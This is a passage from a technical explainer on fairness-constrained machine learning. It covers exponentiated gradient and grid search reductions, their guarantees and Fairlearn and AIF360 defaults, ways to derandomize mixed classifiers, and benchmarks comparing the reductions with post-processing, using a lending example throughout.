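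The constants also matter for small groups. The proof's margin for a group's approval rate is at least 2/√nⱼ + √(ln(2/δ)/(2nⱼ)), where δ is the accepted chance of failure, even before allowing for the flexibility of H. With δ = 0.05, the margin is at least 47 percentage points for group b's 50 borrowers, which makes the guarantee useless, and at least 3.4 points for a group of 10,000.

Equalized odds divides the data further, so the guarantee depends on the rarest combination of group and label, which in the bank's data is the 20 defaulters in group b. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows that this dependence is unavoidable if the definition compares rates within groups. The paper also gives a simple test that distinguishes a perfectly fair classifier from one whose rates differ by at least α between two groups (this α is a disparity,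 not the exponent above). When the rarest combination makes up 10% of the population, as in the bank's data, the paper's formula gives about 103,000 as the number of records needed to detect a difference of 10 points with 95% confidence.

Woodworth and colleagues also found a statistical weakness in training under a fairness constraint. The more flexible H is, the more likely it is to contain a rule that looks fair on the training records by luck. They propose training with the constraint on half of the data, then using the other half to adjust the result with Hardt and colleagues' method. The remaining unfairness no longer depends on how flexible H is, but the bank must know each applicant's group.

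### What Fairlearn runs

In practice, people run far fewer rounds than Theorem 1 allows. Fairlearn's current ExponentiatedGradient class stops after at most 50 by default. Its eps setting, 0.01 by default, determines the cap on the multipliers. An older copy of the source code, Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py*, sets this cap to B = 1/eps, which is 100 when eps is 0.01. For that B and ν = 0.01, Theorem 1 allows billions of rounds, about 50 million times Fairlearn's default limit.

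Theorem 1 gives the latest round at which the algorithm can stop, but the stopping test may succeed much earlier. Theorem 2 holds for any pair with a small enough gap, however the software found it. The older code starts with a learning rate of 2/B, 1,600 times the rate in Theorem 1 for these settings, and reduces it if the gap isn't shrinking fast enough. From the second round on, it also solves a linear program after each round for the best mixture of all the classifiers collected so far, and keeps that mixture if its gap is no larger than that of the plain average. In the bank example, the linear program would find the 4/9 mixture in round five, as soon as the oracle had returned both rules.

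*demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, a notebook that runs Fairlearn's code through the AIF360 toolkit, needed 29 oracle calls, but the Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* warns that convergence can be slow and sensitive to the learning rate and tolerance. If the older code has not converged after 50 rounds, it returns the mixture with the smallest gap it found and records that gap as `best_gap_`, so users should check this value before relying on the theorems.

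The eps setting is also easy to misunderstand. In the older code, it set both the allowed disparity and the cap B, which was 1/eps. Since version 0.5.0 it has set only the cap, but the current documentation still describes it as the allowed violation.

### Imperfect learners

The analysis above assumes that the learner finds the lowest-cost classifier in every round. If the cost of its classifier can exceed the minimum by up to ξ, the step in the chain of inequalities that uses the best response holds only to within ξ, and the guaranteed gap becomes ζ/T + ξ. Running more rounds reduces ζ/T but not ξ.

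The learner's errors also affect the stopping test, which relies on the learner to find the best alternative to Q̂. If the learner misses it, the gap can look up to ξ smaller than it is, and the algorithm may stop too early and report an accuracy it has not reached.

A large B makes this worse because it allows larger weights. In the lender example, group a has 25% of the records. If the multiplier on the constraint that keeps group a's approval rate from being too low is 100, the penalty for approval falls by 300 in group a and rises by 100 in group b, so the average weight is about 150. A learner that misses the best rule by 1% of the total weight then has ξ = 1.5, which makes the error guarantee meaningless. Multipliers this extreme may never occur in a given run, but the theorems have to cover them.

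Woodworth and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can avoid the problem in general, assuming that refuting random K-XOR, a problem about random logical formulas, is hard. For linear predictors whose yes-or-no decisions must satisfy equalized odds, no such algorithm can always come within 1/8 of the best fair predictor's hinge loss, a continuous substitute for the error, while keeping the differences between the groups' rates below 1/8. This remains true even if the algorithm may return a randomized or nonlinear rule. In their proof, one group has only two kinds of members, with proportions chosen so that a rule can be fair only if it also makes accurate predictions for the other group. An efficient algorithm for fair learning would therefore solve an ordinary learning problem that is already known to be hard under the same assumption.

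The reduction is consistent with this because its theorems bound the number of oracle calls, not the time each call takes. If the calls are the hard part, fairness adds little difficulty to a problem that practitioners already handle routinely with imperfect learners. A learner that works well on ordinary weighted data should also work well here, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

Woodworth and colleagues propose equalized correlations, a condition weaker than equalized odds that restricts only the covariances between prediction, group and label. For linear predictors with a convex loss, this condition is a single linear constraint, which makes training tractable. In general, though, a predictor can satisfy it and still violate equalized odds.

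They do not conclude that the bank should go back to adjusting outputs. In one of their examples, group membership matches the label 95% of the time and the only other feature matches it 90% of the time. Ordinary training produces a classifier that uses only group membership. Any adjustment that makes this classifier fair leaves it no more accurate than a coin toss, while a classifier that uses only the other feature is fair and has an error of 10%.

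### Identical applicants, different decisions

The bank's mixture approves everyone whom the rule in the table approves. It decides the other 55 of its 200 borrowers at random, with a 5/9 chance of approval each time they apply. Two of them with identical records can get different answers, and someone who applies three times has a 91% chance of at least one approval. Randomness also makes errors harder to reproduce and debug. Fairlearn lets the user fix the random seed, but the older code gives each row of a batch its own random number, so even with a fixed seed an applicant's result depends on their position in the file.

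One reply is that the lottery affects only people on whom the classifiers in the mixture disagree, and that a good mixture needs few classifiers. A linear program can always find an optimal mixture in which the classifiers outnumber the constraints exactly at their limits by at most one, which for the bank means two classifiers. The plain average may contain many more, and the bank has to store all of them. *FIFA* (2022), a paper on fairness with imbalanced data, notes that storing them all becomes impractical for very large models.

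A stronger reply is that some goals can't be met without randomness. Woodworth and colleagues observe that for many populations and families of rules, the only deterministic classifiers that exactly satisfy equalized odds are those that give everyone the same answer. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that randomized classifiers can systematically outperform deterministic ones when many people have the same estimated chance of a positive label. If 10% of applicants have identical features and the best mixture approves half of them, a deterministic rule must approve all or none of them, which puts the overall approval rate 5 percentage points above or below the mixture's.

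When few people share the same features, a deterministic rule can come much closer. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) compares ways of constructing one. Let f(x) be the probability that the mixture approves an applicant with features x. The obvious method, approving whenever f(x) is at least 1/2, loses the accuracy gained by mixing in the bank example. It approves everyone, since even the people in the lottery have f(x) = 5/9.

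Their alternative uses a hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles an applicant's features into a number that looks random. The bank uses that number as the applicant's personal threshold and approves if f(x) reaches it. Applicants with the same features now always get the same decision, so reapplying is pointless. The approval rates stay close to the mixture's if the formula spreads applicants over many different thresholds. The gap is again largest for small groups. Even if each of group b's 50 borrowers gets a separate threshold, the choice of formula typically moves the group's approval rate by about 5 points, compared with about half a point for 5,000 borrowers who all have different features.

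However, two applicants who differ by one dollar of income can get completely different thresholds. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, measure this with a standard under which two people's chances of approval may differ by at most a multiple of the distance between their features, plus a constant. They construct cases in which the original mixture treats everyone almost identically, yet hashing gives nearly any two people different decisions about half the time. An applicant could also exploit this by changing a minor detail to get a new threshold.

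Wu and colleagues also analyze the opposite extreme, a single random threshold for everyone. This preserves the similar treatment of similar people but makes the approval rates less reliable. The bank would draw one of the two rules once and use it forever, so there is a 4/9 chance that group b's disparity stays at 0.225. Their compromise is a locality-sensitive hash, which tends to give similar people the same threshold. It keeps the approval rates close to the mixture's with only a modest loss of similar treatment, provided that the bank can define similarity in a way that allows such a hash.

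Cotter and colleagues argued that treating similar people alike is in tension with matching group rates. In their experiments, group fairness improved as the rules became less orderly. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, objected that this doesn't show that disorder is necessary. Wu and colleagues' compromise suggests that the conflict is at least less severe than simple hashing makes it look.

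*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, a newer paper, fixes the multipliers at their learned values and trains one last classifier on the resulting costs. This classifier may be less accurate or mildly violate the constraints. In the bank problem, for example, the two rules have equal cost at the equilibrium multiplier of 0.289, so this last step could return either the one that is too unfair or the one that approves everyone. The same tie occurs in any equilibrium whose best mixture contains several classifiers, because each of them is a best response to the equilibrium multipliers. A richer family may contain a deterministic rule close to the mixture, but the learner is not guaranteed to return it.

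## Grid search for a single deterministic classifier

A bank that wants one fixed rule doesn't need to solve the two-player game or randomize among classifiers. It can choose several multiplier settings in advance, train one classifier for each, and keep the one with the best tradeoff between error and disparity. Agarwal and colleagues call this grid search and consider it reasonable when there are very few constraints, as with demographic parity between two groups.

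Each training run works like one round of exponentiated gradient, but its result does not affect the next run, so the bank can do them all at the same time on different computers.

A fine enough grid search is likely to find a useful classifier, because every classifier in the best mixture minimizes the Lagrangian at the equilibrium multipliers. Training at a grid point near those multipliers may therefore produce one of those classifiers.

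### How many dimensions the grid needs

Demographic parity with two groups has two signed multipliers, λ_a and λ_b, which suggests a two-dimensional grid. But the multipliers affect the learner only through the changes they make to the cost of approval:

δ_a = λ_a/p_a − λ_a − λ_b and δ_b = λ_b/p_b − λ_a − λ_b.

Multiplying each change by its group's share of the records and adding the results gives

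p_a δ_a + p_b δ_b = (λ_a + λ_b) − (p_a + p_b)(λ_a + λ_b) = 0,

because the two shares add up to 1. Once the bank has chosen δ_a, the other change has to be δ_b = −p_a δ_a/p_b, so a one-dimensional grid over δ_a covers every case. The changes of −0.3 and +0.1 in the earlier lender's costs are one point on such a grid.

One multiplier is redundant because the overall approval rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by group size. The groups' disparities, weighted the same way, therefore sum to zero, so the last disparity can be calculated from the others. With k groups, the grid needs k − 1 dimensions.

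For equalized odds, the changes cancel separately among repayers and among defaulters:

p_(a,y) δ_(a,y) + p_(b,y) δ_(b,y) = 0 for each label y.

The first bank had 120 repayers in group a and 30 in group b. Lowering the cost of approving group b's repayers by 0.4 raises it by 0.1 for group a's repayers. The bank must also choose a change for the defaulters, 30 in group a and 20 in group b. Lowering the cost by 0.3 for group b's defaulters raises it by 0.2 for group a's. The grid therefore needs two dimensions for two groups and 2(k − 1) for k groups. Equal opportunity restricts only the repayers' rates, so it needs k − 1.

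The number of models grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten values per dimension, the bank has to train this many:

| Groups | Dimensions, demographic parity | Models | Dimensions, equalized odds | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 100 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,000 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| 8 | 7 | 10 million | 14 | 100 trillion |

Combining sex with a two-way division by race gives four groups. Agarwal and colleagues had one such data set but did not run grid search on it, because they considered both the three-dimensional search for demographic parity and the six-dimensional search for equalized odds too computationally demanding. Whether the three-dimensional search is practical depends on the learner. Fairlearn's worked example, *GridSearch with Census Data*, trains 31 logistic regressions on about 29,000 records, and the whole script takes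 81 seconds. At that speed, with ten values per dimension, the three-dimensional search would train 1,000 models in about 45 minutes, and the six-dimensional search would train a million in a month. With eight groups, even the search for demographic parity would take about ten months. For exponentiated gradient, by comparison, going from two groups to eight less than doubles the limit on the number of rounds.

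### What the search guarantees

With two groups and demographic parity, the whole penalty comes down to one price on one gap. Approval changes the cost by δ_a in group a and δ_b in group b, so the average penalty is

p_a δ_a μ_a + p_b δ_b μ_b = p_a δ_a (μ_a − μ_b).

Let D(h) be the gap μ_a − μ_b, and let κ be the price p_a δ_a. If the learner is an exact oracle, the classifier h_κ that it returns at price κ satisfies

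err(h_κ) + κD(h_κ) ≤ err(h) + κD(h) for every h in H.

With a weight of 0.5 on the gap, for example, any classifier whose error is 2 percentage points lower must have a gap at least 4 points larger. The inequality also holds when h is a randomized classifier, because a mixture's sum of error and weighted gap is the average of its members' sums. So with a positive weight, no classifier or mixture with an equal or smaller gap can have a lower error.

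D is signed, so a smaller D does not always mean a smaller gap. Suppose group a starts out with the higher approval rate. A positive multiplier rewards any reduction in D, including a reduction from zero to a negative number. If the multiplier is too large, the learner may return a classifier that puts group b far ahead, which can be both less accurate and less fair than one trained with a smaller multiplier. A negative multiplier rewards a larger gap, so the resulting classifier's gap and error are both at least as large as those from ordinary training.

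These statements concern the training records. To extend them to the wider population, the bank can use the sampling margins from Agarwal and colleagues' analysis of exponentiated gradient. Those margins hold for every classifier in H at once, so training more grid points does not widen them.

Unlike exponentiated gradient, grid search doesn't guarantee that the result will come close to meeting the bank's limit on disparity. The limit affects training in exponentiated gradient, but it has no effect in grid search because the term λᵀc drops out of the costs. The bank can apply the limit only when choosing among the trained classifiers, and possibly none of them will meet it.

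### A classifier that no multiplier selects

Suppose H contains only three classifiers, all with disparities in the same direction, and the bank allows a disparity of up to 0.10. Let λ be the penalty weight on disparity.

| | Error | Disparity | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.20λ |
| h2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| h3 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 + 0.10λ |

The most accurate single classifier within the limit is h3. Its penalized error is lower than h1's only if λ is above 0.4, and lower than h2's only if λ is below 0.2. No value of λ satisfies both conditions, so the learner never returns h3. It returns h1 when λ is below 0.3 and h2 when λ is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, h1 and h2 both have a penalized error of 0.16, while h3 has 0.17. Grid search therefore gives the bank h2, with an error of 0.16. An even mixture of h1 and h2 has the same disparity as h3, 0.10, and an error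 of only 0.13.

A finer grid would still miss h3. On a plot of error against disparity, the mixtures of h1 and h2 lie on the straight line between them, and h3 is above that line. Minimizing error plus a weight times disparity can only select points on the lower edge of the region that the mixtures fill. Whenever grid search misses a classifier for this reason, some mixture is at least as accurate with the same disparity. A bank that accepts randomized decisions therefore loses nothing, since it can mix two of the grid's classifiers itself. Agarwal and colleagues' plots of test results include such mixtures, because they show the convex envelope of the grid search classifiers. A bank that insists on one fixed rule does lose something, because h3 is better for its purposes than h2.

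A coarse grid can cause a different failure. Suppose H also contains h4, which has an error of 0.30 and a disparity of 0.40 in the other direction, so its error plus λ times its disparity is 0.30 − 0.40λ. Now h2 minimizes this sum only when λ is between 0.30 and 0.35. A grid of ten evenly spaced values from −2 to 2 includes 0.22 and 0.67 but nothing in between. The learner returns h1 at six of these values and h4 at the other four, and neither classifier meets the limit. A finer grid solves this problem, since a spacing of less than 0.05 guarantees that the search finds h2.

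### GridSearch in Fairlearn

By default, the GridSearch class in Fairlearn generates ten multiplier settings with values between −2 and 2. The grid_size option sets the total number of settings, not the number per dimension. Fairlearn has accepted more than two groups since version 0.4.6. With four groups and demographic parity, the grid has three dimensions, so ten settings give only about two values per dimension. Ten values per dimension would require a grid_size of 1,000.

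The default range can also be wider than the problem needs. For the lender whose group a has 25% of the records, a multiplier of −2 on that group's rate lowers the cost of approval by 6 in group a and raises it by 2 in group b. Everyone in group a then becomes a training example for approval and everyone in group b one for refusal, whether or not they repaid, so the learner is just predicting group membership. In this example, the same happens at any multiplier below −1, and with the groups reversed at any multiplier above 1. Users can change the range, shift the grid or supply their own list of multipliers, so it is sensible to run a coarse grid first and then a finer one around the best results.

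To pick the final classifier, Fairlearn offers a single rule, which minimizes

(1 − w)·error + w·disparity.

The weight w, called constraint_weight, is 0.5 by default. It makes disparity count w/(1 − w) times as much as error, or equally by default, but does not limit disparity. If the bank in the three-classifier example allowed disparities of up to 0.25, it would want h1, but the default rule picks h2, whose score of 0.08 is lower than h1's 0.15. With w = 0.2 the rule picks h1, which would exceed a limit of 0.10. Because the rule uses a weighted sum, it would not pick h3 at any weight, even if h3 were among the candidates.

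An older version of Fairlearn's source file *grid_search.py* calculates both terms on the training data and takes the largest constraint value as the disparity. Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, an older user guide, explains that these values do not depend on difference_bound, the option for the allowed disparity. In that version, a bank therefore gets the same classifier from GridSearch whether it sets difference_bound to 0.10 or 0.01. To apply a limit, the bank has to choose a classifier itself from predictors_, the list of trained classifiers that GridSearch keeps.

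The census example uses 48,842 records from the Adult data set, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a repaid loan and sex as the protected attribute. After training 31 models, the script discards any model if another has a lower error and no more disparity. It then evaluates the rest on the 40% of records it held out from training and leaves the final choice to the user. The discarded models include most of those trained with Lagrange multipliers that were too large or had the wrong sign.

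Users should check which disparity a number measures. The selection rule uses the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate, while the plots in the census example show the difference between the two groups' rates, which can be up to twice as large. For the first bank's original rule, the first measure is 0.225 and the second is 0.30.

Fairlearn's *Mitigations* currently lists six conditions that GridSearch supports: demographic parity, equalized odds, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, equal error rates and bounded group loss. Bounded group loss is the one for regression, and according to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, it also works with more than two classes. Its grid needs k − 1 dimensions for k groups, because the learner minimizes a weighted sum of the groups' losses and only the ratios between the weights matter.

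The older guide describes two variations on the parity conditions. One limits the ratio between each group's rate and the overall rate, which is closer to the four-fifths rule, though not identical. The other applies the condition separately within levels of a control feature, such as income bands. The cost changes then cancel within each band, so for demographic parity with two groups and three bands, the grid needs three dimensions instead of one. The guide warns that a control feature such as income may itself reflect past discrimination.

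Fairlearn does not remove the protected attribute from the features. The user passes the attribute to fit separately, as sensitive_features, and the older code gives the learner the feature table X unchanged. If X has a column for sex, the classifier can use it, and the bank will need to know every applicant's sex. The census example removes the column by hand before training.

### GridSearchReduction in AIF360

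AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness methods, offers the same search as GridSearchReduction. This class wraps Fairlearn's and keeps its defaults of ten settings, a range from −2 to 2 and a constraint weight of 0.5. AIF360 has one version in the style of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, for ordinary data tables, and another for its own data set objects. Users can specify a fairness condition with a keyword, such as "DemographicParity" or "EqualizedOdds", or pass in a Fairlearn constraint object. For regression, the keyword is "GroupLoss", for bounded group loss, and the notebook *demo grid search reduction regression sklearn.ipynb* shows how to use it with absolute, squared or zero-one loss.

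Fairlearn's only selection rule is its weighted sum, so it can return a classifier that exceeds the bank's limit or reject a more accurate one that meets it. The documentation is therefore misleading when it describes the result as the candidate with the lowest training error that satisfies the fairness constraints.

In practice, AIF360 differs from Fairlearn mainly in dropping the protected attribute from the training features by default, though users can keep it by setting drop_prot_attr to False. Without the attribute, the learner has to infer group membership from other features, so the two libraries can return different classifiers for the same data and grid. Agarwal and colleagues kept the attribute in their experiments, so a default AIF360 run does not reproduce their setup. AIF360 is also updated less often. Fairlearn released version 0.14.0 in June 2026, when AIF360's latest release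 was from April 2024.

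## How the reductions compare with other fairness methods in tests

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues reported that their exponentiated gradient reduction matched or beat three older methods on every data set they tried. One of those methods was post-processing, which adjusts the outputs of a finished model. Five years later, a much larger study found that post-processing does at least as well if the model it starts from is accurate enough. It is still unclear whether this holds for lenders who can't use an applicant's group when making a decision.

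### The 2018 experiments

The tests used four data sets:

| Data set | Records | What the classifier predicts | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Whether a defendant reoffends | Race (Black or white) |
| Law school | 20,649 | Whether a student eventually passes the bar exam | Race (Black or white) |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Whether someone has a prestigious occupation | Sex |

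Another test used Adult again, with four groups defined by sex and by whether a person was white or non-white. Agarwal and colleagues trained on a random 75% of each data set and measured error and disparity on the other 25%. They used two learners, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They ran exponentiated gradient with allowed disparities from 0.001 to 0.1, which produced a curve of trade-offs between error and disparity for each data set.

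Two of the baselines, reweighting and relabelling, came from Kamiran and Calders and address only demographic parity. Reweighting trains a classifier once, with fixed weights. Relabelling, which works only with two groups, trains an ordinary classifier, changes the labels of training examples close to its decision boundary until the disparity is gone, and trains again on the altered labels. The remaining baseline was the version of Hardt and colleagues' post-processing that adjusts a classifier's scores. It handles both demographic parity and equalized odds.

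Almost every method reduced disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was the Dutch census data, where the error rose most in relative terms. Exponentiated gradient did better than relabelling, which often gave classifiers that another method beat on both error and disparity. No method had less error than reweighting at the same disparity, but reweighting often left a lot of disparity. Post-processing removed disparity almost completely on the test data, but its error was sometimes higher than that of exponentiated gradient at a statistically indistinguishable disparity. In the other comparisons, the methods tied within the margin of error.

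Reweighting and relabelling normally give one classifier each, so Agarwal and colleagues also tried partial versions, with weaker weights or fewer changed labels. Exponentiated gradient still matched or beat them on the test data. (Its lead on the training data means little, because finding the best trade-offs there is what the algorithm does.)

Grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but its results on the test data were very close to those of exponentiated gradient. One likely reason is that very small training disparities partly reflect chance and don't carry over to new people. The four-group test did not include grid search.

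The tests evaluated post-processing only at zero disparity, so they don't show how well it performs when the user allows some disparity. They also let every method use the protected attribute when making decisions, so they don't measure how well the reductions work without it.

### The case for post-processing

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that researchers had underrated post-processing, a method Hardt helped invent, because of two mistakes in their comparisons. One mistake is to compare a method that allows some disparity with post-processing that allows none. The other is to start from different underlying models, so a better model looks like a better fairness method.

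The bank's table shows how much the first mistake can matter. When a bad loan costs the bank twice as much as a lost good customer, exact equalized odds raised the error from 18.5% to about 27%. Suppose the bank lets the true positive rate and the false positive rate each differ by up to 10 points between the groups. The best adjustment is then to approve one in three of the people the rule refuses in group b and leave group a unchanged. Group b's true positive rate rises from 0.70 to 0.80, against 0.90 in group a, and its false positive rate rises from 0.20 to 0.47, against 0.40. The error is 19.7%. A reduction that allowed a 10-point gap could therefore easily have an error below 27%, but that would not show which method is better.

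Popular software offered only the exact version of post-processing, so Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program for the relaxed one. For each group, it chooses a pair of true and false positive rates that a threshold on the model's scores, or a mixture of thresholds, can achieve. It minimizes the cost of mistakes while keeping the groups' rates within a chosen distance r of each other. Relaxing the constraint can also remove the need for random decisions. In one of their examples, exact equalized odds requires them, but with r = 0.05 the best solution is a fixed threshold for each group.

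Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing" to deal with differences between models. It takes a model trained under a fairness constraint and picks the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. Suppose an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a fairness gap of 30 points, and a model trained with exponentiated gradient is 79% accurate with a gap of 5 points (invented numbers). Neither model is better on both measures, but if unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy to 81%, the ordinary model's underlying scores are better. They hypothesize that post-processing the ordinary model down to a gap of 5 points will then give at least 79% accuracy.

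The experiments used five tasks from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. The tasks were to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, employment and whether someone had moved. The protected attribute was race, with four groups, and the fairness condition was equalized odds. The experiments covered 20 combinations of learner and fairness method, including exponentiated gradient with four learners and grid search with three. Each combination was trained with 50 random hyperparameter settings, which made 1,000 models per task. Repeating the five tasks with only the two largest groups and adding a smaller medical survey brought the total to 11,000 models.

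For each task, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data, picked the most accurate one and post-processed it to every level of disparity. On the test data, this model matched or beat all the others at every level, within 95% confidence intervals. The most accurate model always used boosted trees, but on three tasks it also used a fairness method. On the moving task this was grid search, and on the other two it was a method that first removes correlations between the features and race. So a training-time fairness method can still be useful for producing accurate scores.

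With boosted trees, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM, a fairness-constrained version of boosted trees, had the best trade-offs between accuracy and disparity among the methods that act before or during training. Both did much better than the methods that change the data. But exponentiated gradient and the other reduction took 10 to 100 times as long to train as an ordinary boosted-tree model, while FairGBM added relatively little time. Cruz and Hardt also gave the two reductions 64 GB of memory, compared with a minimum of 16 GB for other jobs. Solving the linear program for post-processing usually took a few seconds.

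The number of groups affects how hard such a test is. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four groups and 0.16 with two. With two groups, the gap on the moving and employment tasks was below 0.01 even without a fairness method, so those tasks are of little use for comparing methods.

### Why the methods often tie

The costs from the reduction help to explain this result. For equalized odds, the reduction changes the cost of approval by δ₁ for a group's repayers and by δ₀ for its defaulters. If an applicant from that group repays with probability p, approval has the lower expected cost when

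p > (1 + δ₀)/(2 + δ₀ − δ₁),

as long as the denominator is positive. With the cost changes from the grid search example (−0.4 for repayers and −0.3 for defaulters in group b, +0.1 and +0.2 in group a), the threshold is 0.7/2.1, or 0.33, in group b and 1.2/2.1, or 0.57, in group a. A learner that knows the group and estimates p well will therefore end up with one threshold per group, which is also what post-processing produces. The reduction gets there by training many models, and post-processing by training one.

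Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that post-processing is close to optimal if a model's scores are close to each person's true probability of the outcome. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the scores from boosted trees are close enough for this to hold on tabular data. They did not test images or text.

In Woodworth and colleagues' counterexample, post-processing does no better than a coin toss because it adjusts yes-or-no decisions that are the same for everyone in a group. Group membership matches the label 95% of the time, and a second feature matches it 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, an accurate score gives members of one group a probability of 0.99 or 0.68, depending on the second feature, and members of the other group 0.32 or 0.01. Thresholds of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the other then recover the fair classifier that uses only the second feature. A bank that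 post-processes should therefore work from scores, though the results can still be poor if its learner is too simple to estimate them well.

The more serious objection is that Cruz and Hardt's result does not help a bank that can't use an applicant's group when making decisions. A reduction needs the group only in training. How much accuracy it loses by not using the group in decisions should depend on how well the other features predict the group.

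### Benchmarks since 2023

Most later comparisons have reached similar conclusions about trade-offs, but they also show that results depend heavily on the setup. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of ten methods, included exponentiated gradient and Cruz and Hardt's relaxed post-processing. One of its tasks was to predict public health insurance, where an ordinary model was 78.8% accurate. The benchmark measured unfairness as the difference between a group's approval rate and the overall rate, divided by the overall rate. When the limit was 0.5 for every combination of the protected attributes, only post-processing and exponentiated gradient met it, with accuracies of 78.3% and 72.3%. They were also the only two to meet a limit of 0.1 on each attribute separately, where their accuracies were 77.5% and 49.6%.

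These numbers probably make the reduction look worse than it is. Its accuracy was still 72.3% when the limit was so loose that the ordinary model met it. The fairness limit can't have caused that gap of more than six points, so the underlying model or some other detail of the setup probably did. Unprocessing is meant to remove this kind of difference.

*ABCFair* also found that results depend on the form of a method's output. Some methods return scores, while exponentiated gradient returns decisions. When the benchmark measured how well each method ranks people, exponentiated gradient reached 65% to 71% under demographic parity, compared with 81.2% for the ordinary model. Post-processing did about as badly. A lender that needs a ranking should not choose either method based on its accuracy at yes-or-no decisions.

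The labels are a more basic problem. One data set in the benchmark, on school performance, has both biased and unbiased labels. Among models trained on the biased labels, fairer ones were less accurate when tested on biased labels but more accurate when tested on unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-offs on biased labels did worse on unbiased ones. If a bank's records reflect past prejudice, the method that wins an ordinary comparison may therefore be the wrong choice. This applies to Cruz and Hardt's comparison as much as to the 2018 one.

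However, there is some evidence that training-time methods can be more accurate than post-processing. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) reports that they reached higher accuracies but in most cases could not reach equally low disparities, especially with more than two classes. It suggests that the training problem is harder to optimize. That fits the theory of the reductions, whose guarantees assume a learner that solves each weighted problem exactly.

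*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest recent test. It ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on 136 combinations of data set and protected attributes, drawn from 44 data sets. With five random splits for each combination, this gave 5,440 models. The seven methods included grid search but not exponentiated gradient. Grid search tended to rank well, along with two methods that try to remove information about the group from the model or the data. But the ranks varied a lot between data sets, no method was consistently best, and many interventions changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01.

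The choice of data sets alone can change which method ranks first. Simson and colleagues found that each of the seven methods came first on at least one data set in their collection. On the three data sets that researchers use most, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, grid search came first at least once on each of the two fairness measures, while the post-processing method never came first. They also found that how easily the protected attribute could be predicted from the other features affected the results of all the methods.

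This experiment does not repeat Cruz and Hardt's, however. The text describes the post-processing method as group-specific thresholds, but a results table labels it calibrated equalized odds, a variant also designed to keep the scores meaningful as probabilities. The "equalized odds difference" measure compares only true positive rates. Every protected attribute had just two values because some of the methods accept only binary attributes.

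Boubekraoui and colleagues compared their multi-class version of exponentiated gradient with six other methods on seven multi-class and three binary data sets. They report that it outperformed the others, with fairness improvements of up to 92%. They also point out that it can be combined with post-processing, which a user can apply after training.

Reductions are harder to apply to tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model, because they work by repeated retraining and these models aren't retrained for each task. A tabular foundation model learns from a large collection of tables in advance, then makes predictions for a new table from labelled examples that the user supplies as input. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) built fairness into the advance training instead. On 120 census tasks, their model improved fairness by 32% to 75%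 compared with the strongest ordinary model of this kind, but lost 2% to 11% in accuracy. It does not need the applicant's group at decision time. The most accurate foundation models in their tests were also among the most unfair. By Cruz and Hardt's argument, those models would be good candidates for post-processing if the lender is allowed to use the applicant's group.

### New data and changed conditions

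A random split, as in 2018, tests a classifier on people from the same population at the same time. Cruz and Hardt's test on a medical survey is slightly harder, because they trained on two survey panels from 2015 and early 2016 and tested on the next panel, from 2016. The data had 49,075 records in total and three racial and ethnic groups. Post-processing the most accurate model again matched or beat every other method, but the confidence intervals were wide. Cruz and Hardt noticed that models trained under a fairness constraint varied a lot in how well they met it on test data, whereas post-processing gave finer control.

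Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested a larger gap between training and use. They trained models on artificial records, generated with random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data, and tested them on real records. The data were Adult, COMPAS, income data from Utah and a simulated data set. They used three learners, 12 levels of privacy and 20 random seeds.

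Exponentiated gradient reduced disparities moderately and kept accuracy close to that of an ordinary model trained on the same artificial data. It generally reduced disparities less than fairness methods trained on the real records. Grid search made almost no difference, apart from isolated improvements. Angelozzi and Arcolezi then scored each method by weighting accuracy (or a similar measure) and disparity equally. The better of two post-processing methods beat the better of the two reductions in 79.2% of 11,088 matched comparisons. Tuning the reductions did not change the overall result.

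The researchers attribute this result to the fact that a reduction learns its correction from the distorted records, while post-processing corrects the model's actual predictions. In the main tests, post-processing made this correction using real records set aside for the purpose, which may have given it an unfair advantage. However, the two post-processing methods still performed better when the researchers replaced those records with privacy-protected ones.

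The post-processing methods may have had another advantage, which is harder to rule out, because they used the protected attribute. The benchmark ran the reductions through AIF360, which by default removes that attribute from the features. If Angelozzi and Arcolezi kept that default, the reductions made decisions without it. Part of the 79.2% would then measure the value of knowing the applicant's group, information that some lenders can't use.

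## Rich subgroup fairness and what its definition protects

All the methods compared so far limit unfairness only between groups that the user lists in advance, which allows fairness gerrymandering. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* opens with a simple example of it.

### Fair by race, fair by sex

Suppose half the applicants are black and half are white, and half of each race are women. A classifier approves black men and white women and refuses everyone else, which gives these approval rates:

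| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
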